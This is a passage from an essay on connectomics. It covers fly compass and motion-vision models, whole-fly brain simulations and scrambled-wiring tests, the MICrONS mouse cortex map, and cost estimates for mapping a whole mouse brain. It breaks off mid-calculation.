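Many animals have neurons that fire when the head points in a particular direction. This signal has to persist even when the animal stands still in the dark, where no landmark can refresh it. *A Minimalistic Representation Model for Head Direction System* (2024) traces the leading theory of how neurons maintain the signal, now called the ring attractor, to work by Skaggs and colleagues and by Zhang in the mid-1990s.

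An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network returns to after a small disturbance. In a ring attractor, each neuron stands for one heading, and we can picture the neurons in a circle in order of heading. Each neuron excites its neighbours, while inhibition spreads around the whole circle. A few neighbouring neurons therefore keep each other active and silence the rest, which creates a single bump of activity that can rest anywhere on the circle.

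Two more sets of neurons move the bump, one during left turns and the other during right turns. Suppose there are eight compass neurons, 45 degrees apart, and the bump is on neuron 3. During a right turn, the right-turn neurons take input from neuron 3 and pass it to neuron 4. Neuron 4 becomes active and inhibition silences neuron 3, so the bump moves 45 degrees. *Learning accurate path integration in ring attractor models* points out that this requires precisely tuned connections, because the bump must move by the right amount from every starting point and at every turning speed.

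Theorists had modeled the rat's sense of direction as a ring of neurons before anyone knew that flies had a compass. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman at Janelia found the fly's compass in the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. They held a fly's head still under a microscope and recorded from neurons there while the fly walked on a ball inside a virtual scene. A single bump of activity moved around the ring as the fly turned. In darkness the bump still followed the fly's turns, although errors built up. Two years later, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to start a second bump elsewhere on the ring, and the first one disappeared, as expected if the two compete through inhibition.

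Like other population recordings, these recordings did not show which connections moved the activity. In 2020 Daniel Turner-Evans and colleagues described the connections in *The Neuroanatomical Ultrastructure and Function of a Biological Ring Attractor*. They found the wiring that theorists had proposed for holding the bump in darkness, shifting it during turns and tying it to visual landmarks. Experiments on individual parts of the circuit supported these roles. The team also found features that nobody had predicted, including feedback connections between branches that both send and receive signals.

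The explanation of the compass draws on a theory, recordings of a population of neurons and a wiring diagram. The wiring was informative largely because researchers knew what to look for. Seung had hoped to use wiring in a similar way, to test for a chain of neurons in the songbird.

The map didn't settle where the compass gets the widespread inhibition that a ring attractor needs. *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* (Chang, Huang and Lo, 2023) describes the source in the fly as still controversial. Some studies attribute the inhibition to a class called ring neurons, and others propose a different source.

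### Motion vision from wiring and a task

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues tested whether they could predict the activity of individual neurons from wiring, without using any recordings. They chose the pathway that detects visual motion because researchers had already measured many of its neurons, so they could check their predictions against those measurements.

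One model of the fly's optic lobe combined several partial maps into a repeating pattern, tiled across 721 columns that each correspond to one facet of the eye. It had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The maps supplied the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, and data on transmitters and receptors determined whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory.

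The maps could not show each neuron's resting voltage, its response speed, or the strength of a single synapse. Lappalainen and colleagues reduced these unknowns to 734 numbers by assuming that neurons of the same type are alike. Without the connectome, they would have had to estimate well over a million.

They set the 734 numbers by training the network to estimate how each part of the scene in a video clip was moving. A small second network converted the neurons' activity into that estimate, but it could use the activity from only one instant at a time. Detecting motion requires comparing one moment with another, so the simulated fly neurons had to make that comparison.

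Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their model and compared the ten that did best on the task with measurements from 26 published studies. Some neurons in the fly's visual system respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Experimenters had established the preference of 32 cell types. The median prediction was right for all 32, and the best version was right for 30. The models also correctly identified the fly's known motion detectors, T4 and T5, with T4 responding to moving bright edges and T5 to moving dark ones. They reproduced the known mechanism in T4, in which fast excitation is followed by delayed inhibition. However, one of T5's main inputs, Tm4, responded the wrong way to brief flashes in the models.

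The 26 studies were already in print, so these were not strictly forecasts, but the training used none of the studies' measurements. The models also make some real forecasts that experimenters can check, such as the suggestion that a cell type called TmY3 detects motion separately from T4.

Lappalainen and colleagues also tested which information the predictions depended on. When they kept the full wiring but set the 734 numbers at random, the models still predicted the preferences for brightening or dimming but predicted direction poorly. When they trained the models on the task but gave them only the connections between cell types, instead of between individual neurons, most predictions were poor. The wiring and the signs of the synapses were therefore enough to predict the brightness preferences, but predicting direction also required training the models on a known task.

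Even the wiring and the task together left some ambiguity. A cell type called T4c responds to upward motion in real flies. The 50 trained models fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion, downward motion, or neither. Their average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The correct group had the lowest error, but its error was less than half a percent below that of the group with the opposite preference, which is a small margin to rely on if nobody has measured the real cell. However, if an experimenter measures T4c's preferred direction and discards the models that get it wrong, the remaining models also have the right brightness preferences for two of T4c's inputs, Mi4 and Mi9.

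Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that the method worked partly because most neurons in a fly connect to few others, which limits the number of ways to perform the task. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, trying to predict each network's activity from only its wiring and task. The typical correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but fell to 0.38 when 80% did. Adding even a noisy estimate of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

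The larger restriction is that someone has to know what the circuit is for. Biologists knew that this part of the fly's brain detects motion long before anyone mapped it completely, but it would be hard to define a training task for many other regions.

### A whole brain with one adjustable number

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map without training the model on any task. They gave every neuron the same properties. Each rests at −52 millivolts. When an upstream neuron fires, the voltage moves up or down by an amount that depends on the number of synapses between the two, then leaks back towards rest. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. The upstream neuron's predicted transmitter determines whether the voltage rises or falls, and nearly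 all the other values came from earlier experiments on flies. The only free parameter was the effect of a single synapse.

A hungry fly extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run, but it fired in only one run out of 100 after they shuffled the connection strengths.

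They then activated each of 106 cell types in the model and, using light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 had one. That gives

(10 + 91) ÷ 106 = 95% correct

This score is less impressive than it sounds, because only 14 of the 106 types had any effect, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. It is much harder to get 10 of 11 positive predictions right by luck.

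Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiment. Excluding the screen of 106 types, 84% agreed. The announcement of a simulated fly that Human Progress reposted in 2026 gives the model's accuracy as 95%, which may be the score from the screen alone.

Some of the model's correct predictions would have been hard to guess. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e helped attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that Ir94e neurons would inhibit feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. It predicted that neurons that sense bitterness would stop that response. Shiu and colleagues confirmed these predictions by activating both groups of neurons in real flies.

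The model also made a prediction about grooming. Two groups of touch neurons in the antenna, JO-CE and JO-F, make 103 and 78 synapses onto a neuron that triggers grooming. From these counts, we would expect both groups to activate it. In the model only JO-CE did so strongly, and recordings from flies showed the same result. The likely reason is that JO-F also excites three neurons that inhibit the target. Silencing those three in the model allowed JO-F to activate the target, though Shiu and colleagues had not yet tried this in a fly. This shows the advantage of simulating the whole network over ranking a neuron's partners by synapse count.

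Two of the model's failures suggest what it leaves out. A cell type called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, but it had no such effect in the model. Phantom probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, and every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so there was no inhibition to remove. Another type, Usnea, is necessary for feeding in real flies but not in the model. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that these cells need to process neuropeptides, the effect was like silencing the cells. Usnea may therefore depend on neuropeptide signals, the same sort that the worm's wiring diagram missed.

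These results look much better than those of the worm simulation that did worse than guessing the average, but the fly model faced an easier test. Most of its predictions were about whether a neuron or behaviour would respond at all, and Shiu and colleagues warn that its exact firing rates are unlikely to be right. The worm simulation had to predict the sizes of responses throughout the head. Feeding and antennal grooming are also fairly direct reactions to a stimulus, like the worm's response to touch.

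Besides the wiring diagram, the fly model needed to include whether each synapse was excitatory or inhibitory. It also relied on earlier experiments that had identified the sugar-sensing neurons to stimulate and the neuron to watch, MN9. With that information, Shiu and colleagues could make predictions about neurons that nobody had recorded.

### How many neurons to record

Neither model included data on the properties of individual neurons. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025) studied how much this matters using pairs of artificial networks. One network, the teacher, stands for a real brain. The other, the student, has the same connections but starts without the right values for properties such as how easily each neuron becomes active. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked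 whether it also matched the rest.

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a talk on this research, Beiran reports that a connectome is often not enough to determine a network's activity, even when the network performs a known task. The three groups of T4c models are an example. But when the student network could match the activity of a small number of recorded neurons, it predicted the unrecorded ones far better than chance, which a student without the connectome could not do.

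The number of recordings required depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the size of the network. For example, if a thousand compass neurons share a single bump of activity, the bump's position largely determines what each neuron is doing, so recording a few might be enough to infer the others. A region with many unrelated signals active at once would need more recordings, even if it had fewer neurons. The theory also indicates which neurons are most worth recording.

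Two of the teacher networks used real wiring, from the larva's movement circuit and the adult's compass, but their activity was simulated. Fitting the student was also easier than fitting a model to a real brain, because the student was the same general kind of network as the teacher and only the right values had to be found. Real neurons may differ from the model in ways that no choice of values can fix, for instance by sending peptides to cells they have no synapses with. But Creamer, Leifer and Pillow fitted a model of the worm in much the same way, and it did well.

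If a connectome lets researchers infer the activity of thousands of neurons from recordings of a few, then it makes population recordings more valuable, and the choice between funding one or the other is less simple than the argument from precedent implies.

### Flies in bodies and video games

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company called this an "uploaded" fly brain. Eon's adviser Alex Wissner-Gross wrote, according to Futurism, that simulating a mouse was now a question "of scale, not of kind".

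Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest. Its simulated fly combines Shiu and colleagues' brain model with an existing body simulation called NeuroMechFly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals to the brain model and reads the activity of a handful of output neurons. The team decided by hand how those neurons' firing should affect the body. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, turn the resulting commands into leg movements. The fly also includes Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, but the team calls its contribution "decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour.

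Comparing such a fly with one that has a scrambled connectome would help show how much its behaviour depends on the wiring. In Eon's fly, scrambling would very likely stop sugar from triggering feeding, because shuffling the connection strengths nearly always did so in the original brain model. But the trained controllers would probably still make the fly walk, so its realistic leg movement is almost no evidence about the wiring.

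Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues illustrated this point in a preprint. They used deep learning to connect a network based on the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body, and called the result a digital sphinx. The simulated fly walked. A worm has no legs, so the skill must have come mostly from the training.

In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the publication of the male fly's map, and programmers began to experiment with using it to play video games. Gizmodo describes a project by the software engineer Alex Wormuth in which each frame of *Doom* stimulates sensory neurons, neural activity operates the game's controls, and damage to the player stimulates two dopamine neurons. Another developer, Jessica Paquette, used the fly's data to play *Super Mario 64*.

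In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault reports that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a complete loop from sensation to movement through the connectome. The maker of a fly that plays *Beat Saber*, a game of hitting blocks in time to music, said that it had overlearned one track, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. A scrambled connectome would almost certainly play that track just as well. Other projects train a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjust the connectome itself until it plays. Mineault enjoys them but writes that in such cases "the connectome is beside the point". The *Doom* project at least tries to use the fly's own dopamine neurons for learning, but showing that the wiring helps would require training a scrambled version in the same way and comparing the scores.

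### What scrambling the wiring changes

Some researchers have compared the real connectome with a scrambled one. A good scramble changes which neurons connect but keeps simpler features of the network, such as how many connections each neuron has. Otherwise, the real connectome might perform better only because the scrambled one behaves abnormally.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons from the map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, using Shiu and colleagues' parameters and no training. Two fixed rules linked the simulated neurons to the NeuroMechFly body: odours set the firing of the smell-sensing neurons, and the output neurons controlled walking. They put 20 simulated flies in nine arenas, with 32 odour sources behind walls in total, and measured the average number of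 sources each fly reached.

| Version | Sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 |
| Scrambled wiring | 5.80 |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 |

The scramble preserved every neuron's sign and number of connections, so the large difference must come from which neurons connect to which. But the researchers chose where to read the turning signal, and took part of it directly from output neurons of the mushroom body, which are known to affect whether a fly approaches a smell. A scrambled network might carry the same information in neurons the rule doesn't read. So the result is a fair test of a more specific claim, that the real wiring delivers the right information to the neurons where biologists would expect to find it.

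Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and seven met the criteria they had written down beforehand. A pathway generally worked if it supplied about 2% or more of its target's input. One failure was the last step of the fly's escape response, where the giant fibre neuron makes only 13 chemical synapses onto a motor neuron that triggers the jump. Gap junctions strengthen this connection in real flies, and the connection worked when the researchers added a substitute for them.

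Other results are less encouraging. A simulated odour activated 68% of the cells that should represent it in the mushroom body, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly, until the researchers cut the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength. Water activated MN9 in Shiu and colleagues' simulated fly but not in this one, even though the parameters were the same. The difference could come from the two flies or from how people reconstructed them, and in either case a prediction from one connectome may not hold in another.

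Scrambling can also show which parts of a behaviour depend on the details of the wiring. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulated the leg circuits of two male flies and 30 scrambled versions of each. Many scrambled networks produced a rhythm, and 9 of the 30 for one fly and 14 for the other were at least as rhythmic as the original. Rhythmic leg movement in a model is therefore poor evidence that the model's wiring is right.

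Walking also requires the muscles that bend a joint to alternate with those that straighten it. Guan and colleagues scored this alternation on a scale where 1 means perfect alternation and negative numbers mean that opposing muscles tend to be active together. The two real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, while the best scrambled versions scored 0.14 and 0.08. The alternation came from a wiring pattern that Sherrington proposed more than a century ago, in which neurons that excite one muscle also inhibit its opponent. Both flies had this pattern, but none of the scrambled networks did. When the researchers swapped inputs between opposing groups of motor neurons, the alternation disappeared, but swapping inputs within a group left most of it intact. The connectome thus provided a modest explanation of one feature of walking.

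*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (Therianos, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulation of the larva's brain. In the simulation, how strongly the network amplified signals depended mostly on simple statistics, such as how many partners each neuron has, but where the signals went depended on the exact wiring. A narrow input reached about a fifth of the neurons in the real network and two thirds of them in scrambled versions.

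These three studies did not train any connections. When training enters, the advantage of the real wiring can shrink or vanish, even for the compass. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Yad trained a model with the male fly's compass wiring to remember a heading. It was off by only 1.7 degrees, better than 24 of 30 scrambled networks that kept each neuron's number of connections. But if the real wiring were no different from the scrambles, it would still do at least that well about 23% of the time:

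(6 scrambles that did at least as well + 1) ÷ (30 scrambles + 1) = 0.23

On a second task, keeping track of turns, all 30 scrambled networks did better than the real one. The evidence that the fly's compass is a ring attractor also rests on recordings and on experiments with individual cells, so this result doesn't overturn it. Training apparently let the scrambled networks hold a heading using a distorted loop of activity instead, which was good enough for a short test.

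A scrambled network can also outperform the real connectome because scrambling adds shortcuts that make the test easier. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) evolved simulated animals with simplified fly brains to search for food. In the real connectome, only 0.012% of the smell system's output goes directly to the neurons that command movement. Two standard scrambling methods raised this to more than 10%, creating shortcuts from smell to movement. Adding such shortcuts to the real connectome improved its performance in all ten repetitions. A real fly has to do more than follow smells in a simple arena, so its lack of shortcuts may well be useful for other tasks.

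The outcome of a test can depend on facts about neurons that the wiring diagram leaves out. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) reports tests of a model of learning in the mushroom body, where the cells that represent smells come in several subtypes. When the model treated the subtypes as equally excitable, the real wiring beat scrambled wiring under every training procedure. When the researchers matched the mix of active subtypes to what imaging had found in flies, the result reversed. The model then learned with the real wiring at only 1 of 120 settings of its other parameters, compared with 34% and 28% of settings for two kinds of scrambled wiring. Real flies do learn smells with this wiring, so the researchers attribute the failure to the model, which may lack some of the feedback that normally controls these cells.

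## Mapping part of the mouse brain and pricing the whole, 2009 to 2026

A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly's, and nobody has mapped them all. In 1979 Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, wrote that it was "no use asking for the impossible", such as the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. In 2016 the US government asked for roughly that, and according to The New York Times (2025) it set aside $100 million.

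The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, paid for the project, called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS). IARPA wanted a map of circuits in the cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, and hoped to learn algorithms from it that engineers could use in AI.

### One cubic millimetre of visual cortex

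*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 100 scientists made the map. At Baylor College of Medicine, they recorded about 76,000 neurons in one mouse while it stood or ran on a treadmill and watched videos, mostly ten-second clips of films, sports and a virtual environment. They then shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute, where a machine cut the recorded tissue into 27,972 slices. People watched the machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, because losing several slices in a row could have ruined the map. Five electron microscopes took six months to photograph the slices, and a team at Princeton aligned and segmented the images.

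The block measured 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 millimetres, or 0.93 cubic millimetres, which is about 0.2% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give its contents as about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. (Counts of more than 200,000 cells include cells that are not neurons.)

The software traced dendrites well. When proofreaders checked a sample, 99% of the incoming synapses belonged to the neuron that the software had assigned them to. Axons are thinner and longer, and the software often failed to follow them. Correcting an axon takes between 100 and 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 edits of the main kind in a week, so one axon can take from a day to two weeks. By September 2024 the team had corrected the axons of 1,433 neurons, about 1.2% of the total, and had not followed all of those to their ends.

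That small fraction is still useful because the receiving side of a synapse is nearly always right, so correcting one axon reveals hundreds or thousands of connections at once. One neuron, for example, has 1,412 outgoing synapses, of which 1,053 lead to cells that researchers can identify.

Dividing $100 million by 1,433 gives about $70,000 for each neuron with a corrected axon, over four times the worm's cost per neuron. This measure is rather unfair, since the money also paid for the recordings and for new microscopes and software, some of which later helped to map the fly. Still, the mouse fits the first premise of the argument from precedent, that maps are expensive, much better than the worm does. It is weaker evidence for the second premise, that complete maps explained little, because the map of the cubic millimetre is far from complete.

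### Which neurons connect

Earlier experiments on small patches of cortex had shown that neurons with similar responses are more likely to be connected. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025), Ding, Fahey and colleagues tested whether this holds across cortical layers and between visual areas.

Ding and colleagues took 148 neurons with corrected axons and compared each one with three groups of other neurons. Neurons in the first group received at least one synapse from it. Neurons in the second group had a dendrite within five micrometres of its axon, close enough to connect, but received no synapse from it. Neurons in the third group were in the same region, but their dendrites never came that close. For each pair, they calculated how similarly the two neurons responded to a large set of videos.

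Connected pairs of neurons had the most similar responses on average, followed by pairs that came close without connecting, and then pairs that never came close. So axons tend to travel among neurons with responses similar to their own neuron's, and to form synapses with the most similar of the neurons they pass. The pattern held within the primary visual area, within the higher areas, and for connections in both directions between them.

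A visual neuron responds to particular features, such as edges at a certain angle, in a particular part of the scene. Ding and colleagues found that one neuron's axon ran alongside another's dendrites for longer when the two neurons responded to similar features or to nearby parts of the scene. But once the two neurons were close enough to connect, only responding to similar features made a synapse more likely. The researchers also found that neurons receiving input from the same cell resemble each other more than their individual resemblance to that cell would predict.

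These rules describe averages, and some of the effects are tiny. Synapses between similar neurons tend to be larger, but the correlation is only 0.032. Similarity therefore accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in synapse size (0.032 squared), which is too little to predict the strength of a particular connection.

The New York Times reports that the team identified distinct kinds of inhibitory neurons that link only to certain other types of cell. Mariela Petkova, a Harvard biophysicist who was not involved, told the Times that the brain is "a lot less messy than people thought".

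Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images, to see whether connecting like with like might be useful. The network developed the same tendency during training, and removing connections between similar units reduced its accuracy more than removing equally strong connections at random. This makes it less likely that the pattern in mice is an accident, though it doesn't show that a mouse needs it.

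### Predicting the activity without the wiring

The same project also produced a model of the visual cortex without using wiring data. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's activity from the video the mouse watched, its running and its eye movements. Most of the network is a shared core, trained on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. To model a new mouse, the researchers kept the core fixed and fitted only the parts specific to that animal and its neurons.

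They scored the model by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation any model could reach given the noise in the responses, so the best possible score is 1. With under 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse, the model scored above 0.65 for the typical neuron on videos it had not been trained on. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. For the MICrONS mouse, the typical score was between 0.58 and 0.76, depending on the recording session.

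The model also worked on kinds of images it had not been trained on, such as moving dots and drifting stripes. For the 11% of neurons that most strongly preferred edges at a certain angle, the predicted angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one.

The model also predicted some anatomy. It represents what each neuron responds to as a list of 512 numbers. From these numbers alone, a simple classifier correctly identified which of four visual areas a neuron was in 68% of the time (25% by chance) and which of 11 cell types it belonged to 32% of the time (9% by chance).

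The wiring diagram shows which neurons contact which, but it has no comparable record of predicting activity. None of these three papers reports a simulation of the cubic millimetre like the one Shiu and colleagues ran of the fly's brain. Such a simulation would have been hard because so few axons had been corrected and many of the inputs came from neurons outside the block.

Ding and colleagues needed both products to find their rule. The mouse had watched only six clips enough times for them to compare its neurons' responses reliably, so they showed the model 250 new clips and compared the simulated responses. They got the same main results when they repeated the analysis with the real recordings.

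The mouse results support the fourth premise, that population-level approaches return more for the money, but only for predicting neurons' responses. Wang and colleagues' model contains no connections between the mouse's neurons, so it cannot predict the effect of cutting a connection, and it does not explain how the cortex produces the responses. It is also hard to say how much more these approaches return for the money, because nobody has published separate budgets for the recordings and the map.

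These results did not meet the project's original aim of finding algorithms for AI. David Markowitz, who used to manage the programme at IARPA, told Lab Manager that the work was "a watershed moment for neuroscience" and compared it to the Human Genome Project, but his praise was not for a new algorithm. The closest thing to one is the artificial network that learned to connect like with like, and it did so through ordinary training, not by copying the mouse. AI contributed more to the project than it gained, since the team used it to trace the neurons and model their activity. The data are public, so someone may still find an algorithm in them.

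### What a whole mouse would cost

In 2014, researchers estimated that photographing a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes could cost less than $100 million. They gave no firm price for tracing the neurons, because better software might make it much cheaper. They thought that reading molecular labels with light microscopes might bring the cost of the whole job below $10 million, and that a method based on DNA sequencing, without images, might cost under $1 million. As of 2026, nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain by any of these methods.

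The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published a much more detailed plan in 2023. As Schons summarises it, imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. Andrew Payne, who founded E11 Bio, adapts Wellcome's figures into a breakdown by stage in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024).

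| Stage | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 5 years |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |

With these figures, E11 Bio's claim that proofreading takes more than 95% of the cost is true only at the top of the range:

7 ÷ (7 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 86%

21 ÷ (21 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 95%

Either way, it is by far the largest item. The breakdown also omits storage, and Payne mentions elsewhere that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion.

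Estimates of the labour differ more. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, the charity's own summary, says that proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years. Mineault and colleagues, citing the same plan, say 300,000 to a million. The larger figures fit the dollar estimates better if low-paid contractors do the work. At $7 billion for 300,000 person-years, each year of work would cost about $23,000, and at $21 billion for a million, $21,000. Zanichelli and colleagues put outsourced proofreading at $10 an hour, or $20,000 for a 2,000-hour year. With only 100,000 person-years, each year of work would cost between $70,000 and $210,000.

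All of these figures are cost estimates based on 2023 methods, and Wellcome published them partly to argue for better methods. It recommends a complete mouse map as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. The US National Institutes of Health started a programme in 2023 that, according to Schons, aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033. Funding may be a problem. The New York Times reports that Congress cut the parent programme's budget by 40% in 2024 and that a further 20% cut followed in 2025.

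### Swollen tissue and barcoded neurons

The lowest cost estimates depend on replacing electron microscopes with light microscopes. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, so it cannot resolve thin axons. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a gel like the absorbent material in nappies, anchor the tissue's proteins to it and add water. The gel swells evenly and pulls the proteins apart without changing their arrangement. If the tissue swells to 20 times its original width, a microscope that resolves 250 nanometres can separate features that were originally 12.5 nanometres apart.

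Zanichelli and colleagues describe a test called LICONN, published in 2025, in which researchers traced neurons in expanded mouse tissue about as accurately as in electron microscope images. They imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours with a standard microscope. At that rate, imaging a whole mouse brain would take one microscope about 370 years, or 75 microscopes about five. Using that many is conceivable because they are far cheaper than electron microscopes, but nobody has expanded and imaged a whole mouse brain finely enough to trace its wiring.

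Researchers can also stain expanded tissue for particular proteins to show some details that electron microscopes miss. The LICONN team used this to distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses and to reveal gap junctions, neither of which was easy to do with the electron microscope images of the worm or the fly.

Swelling the tissue saves little proofreading by itself, because software still has to follow grey fibres from slice to slice. To make the fibres easier to tell apart, E11 Bio gives each neuron a barcode. Researchers inject harmless viruses that carry genes for a set of small protein tags, and each neuron produces a random subset of the tags, which serves as its barcode. To read the barcode in each fibre, the researchers wash the expanded tissue with glowing antibodies that stick to particular tags, photograph it, and repeat with other antibodies until they have checked for every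 tag.

When a fibre runs into a damaged patch of tissue and several fragments come out on the other side, a proofreader working from grey images has to judge by shape and direction which one continues the fibre. With barcodes, software can look for the fragment with the same tags. Comparing barcodes also exposes false merges, because a single neuron's barcode should not change along its length.

E11 Bio's early version used 18 tags, which allows

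2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations.

If every neuron had an even chance of making each tag, two unrelated neurons would match once in 262,144 times. With 100 wrong fragments near the damage, the chance that any of them matched would be about 0.04%. But about 267 of the 70 million neurons would share each combination, so a barcode could identify a neuron only when combined with its position. Payne hopes to reach millions or billions of combinations.

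Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the virus delivering the tags has to reach nearly every neuron, but one of the better viruses for injecting into the bloodstream reaches only 5% to 20% of the brain's cells. A neuron without tags is no easier to trace than before. Proteins also spread unevenly within a neuron, so the far end of an axon may show a different barcode from the cell body. Software would then wrongly split the neuron.

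Payne predicts that barcodes, cheaper microscopes and faster software will together reduce the cost of a whole mouse brain at least 100-fold. A 100-fold reduction would bring Wellcome's range for proofreading down to $70–210 million. In *Barcoding Brains*, an essay about E11 Bio, Balwit reports the goal as $100 million and five years, but adds that how much labour barcodes will save "is not yet known". Payne expects later brains to cost tens of millions of dollars, or perhaps only $10 million, because the microscopes and development work will already have been paid for.

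These claims come from a few connected people. E11 Bio develops the barcoding method and was looking for funders and partners when Payne published the roadmap. The $10 million figure is from a blog post by Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory helped E11 Bio with its pilot study, and the post's title includes the condition "if it eliminates proofreading". Schons, who does not work for E11 Bio, also describes a path to a mouse map for about $100 million, though later in the same essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. He is arguing for large investments in brain emulation, and Payne is among the experts he thanks. The figures may still be right, but I would trust them more if they came from a group without a stake in the method.

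### Software that proofreads

Barcodes may be unnecessary if software gets good enough at correcting its own mistakes. In May 2025 researchers at Google released PATHFINDER, which proposes many ways of joining fragments into neurons. A second network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, then scores how much each proposal looks like a real neuron. Branches in implausible places or sudden changes of direction lower the score, so the system can reject many of the errors that a person would otherwise have to find.

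Zanichelli and colleagues report that PATHFINDER increases proofreading throughput 84-fold, and Schons gives the new rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, a whole mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would need

500,000,000,000 ÷ 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours ≈ 3,700 person-years.

This would cost $74 million at $10 an hour, instead of billions, and about $370 million at $50 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for the fly. At the old speed, 84 times slower, the work would take about 310,000 person-years. That is close to the bottom of the range Mineault and colleagues give, so the figures are at least consistent with each other.

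But the 84-fold gain came from one set of very clean images. Zanichelli and colleagues say it would be a "step-change" if it held up on other data. They also mention a more ordinary fivefold gain in a block of mouse hippocampus, an area involved in memory. That gain suggests that correcting a difficult axon in a new cubic millimetre of cortex might cost about $80.

Automated proofreading had not produced a finished mammalian map by 2026. That year, Schons still put the cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000. Even for the larval zebrafish, whose brain is far smaller than the mouse's, proofreading was the most laborious part of the project and was still under way. AutoProof helped with the male fly's map, but it barely raised the share of complete connections.

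### From $16,500 to $100 a neuron, and perhaps to 43 cents

Mapping a neuron costs far less now than it did for the worm, although the available figures do not all cover the same work.

| Animal | Cost per neuron | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | $16,500 | All stages, in 2025 dollars |
| Adult fly, 2024 | about $290 | Balwit's total of over $40 million, divided by 139,255 neurons |
| Larval zebrafish, mid-2020s | about $100 | All stages, with proofreading unfinished |
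| Mouse, mid-2020s | $400 to $1,000 | Proofreading only |

Balwit's total for the fly is well above the rough estimates based on proofreading hours, probably because it includes years of imaging and software development. The zebrafish figure is partly a forecast because the map is unfinished. The mouse figures are for difficult neurons with long, branching axons, and simpler neurons would cost less.

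From the worm to the zebrafish, the cost fell by a factor of 165 in about 40 years. If a mouse neuron cost as little as a zebrafish neuron, the whole brain would come to

70,000,000 × $100 = $7 billion,

which happens to be the bottom of Wellcome's range for proofreading. At $1,000 a neuron, it would be $70 billion. Wellcome's plan therefore already assumed that proofreading would become cheaper than it was for most of the neurons in the cubic millimetre, or that most neurons would be easier.

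Now take $30 million as an example of the "tens of millions" that Payne expects later brains to cost:

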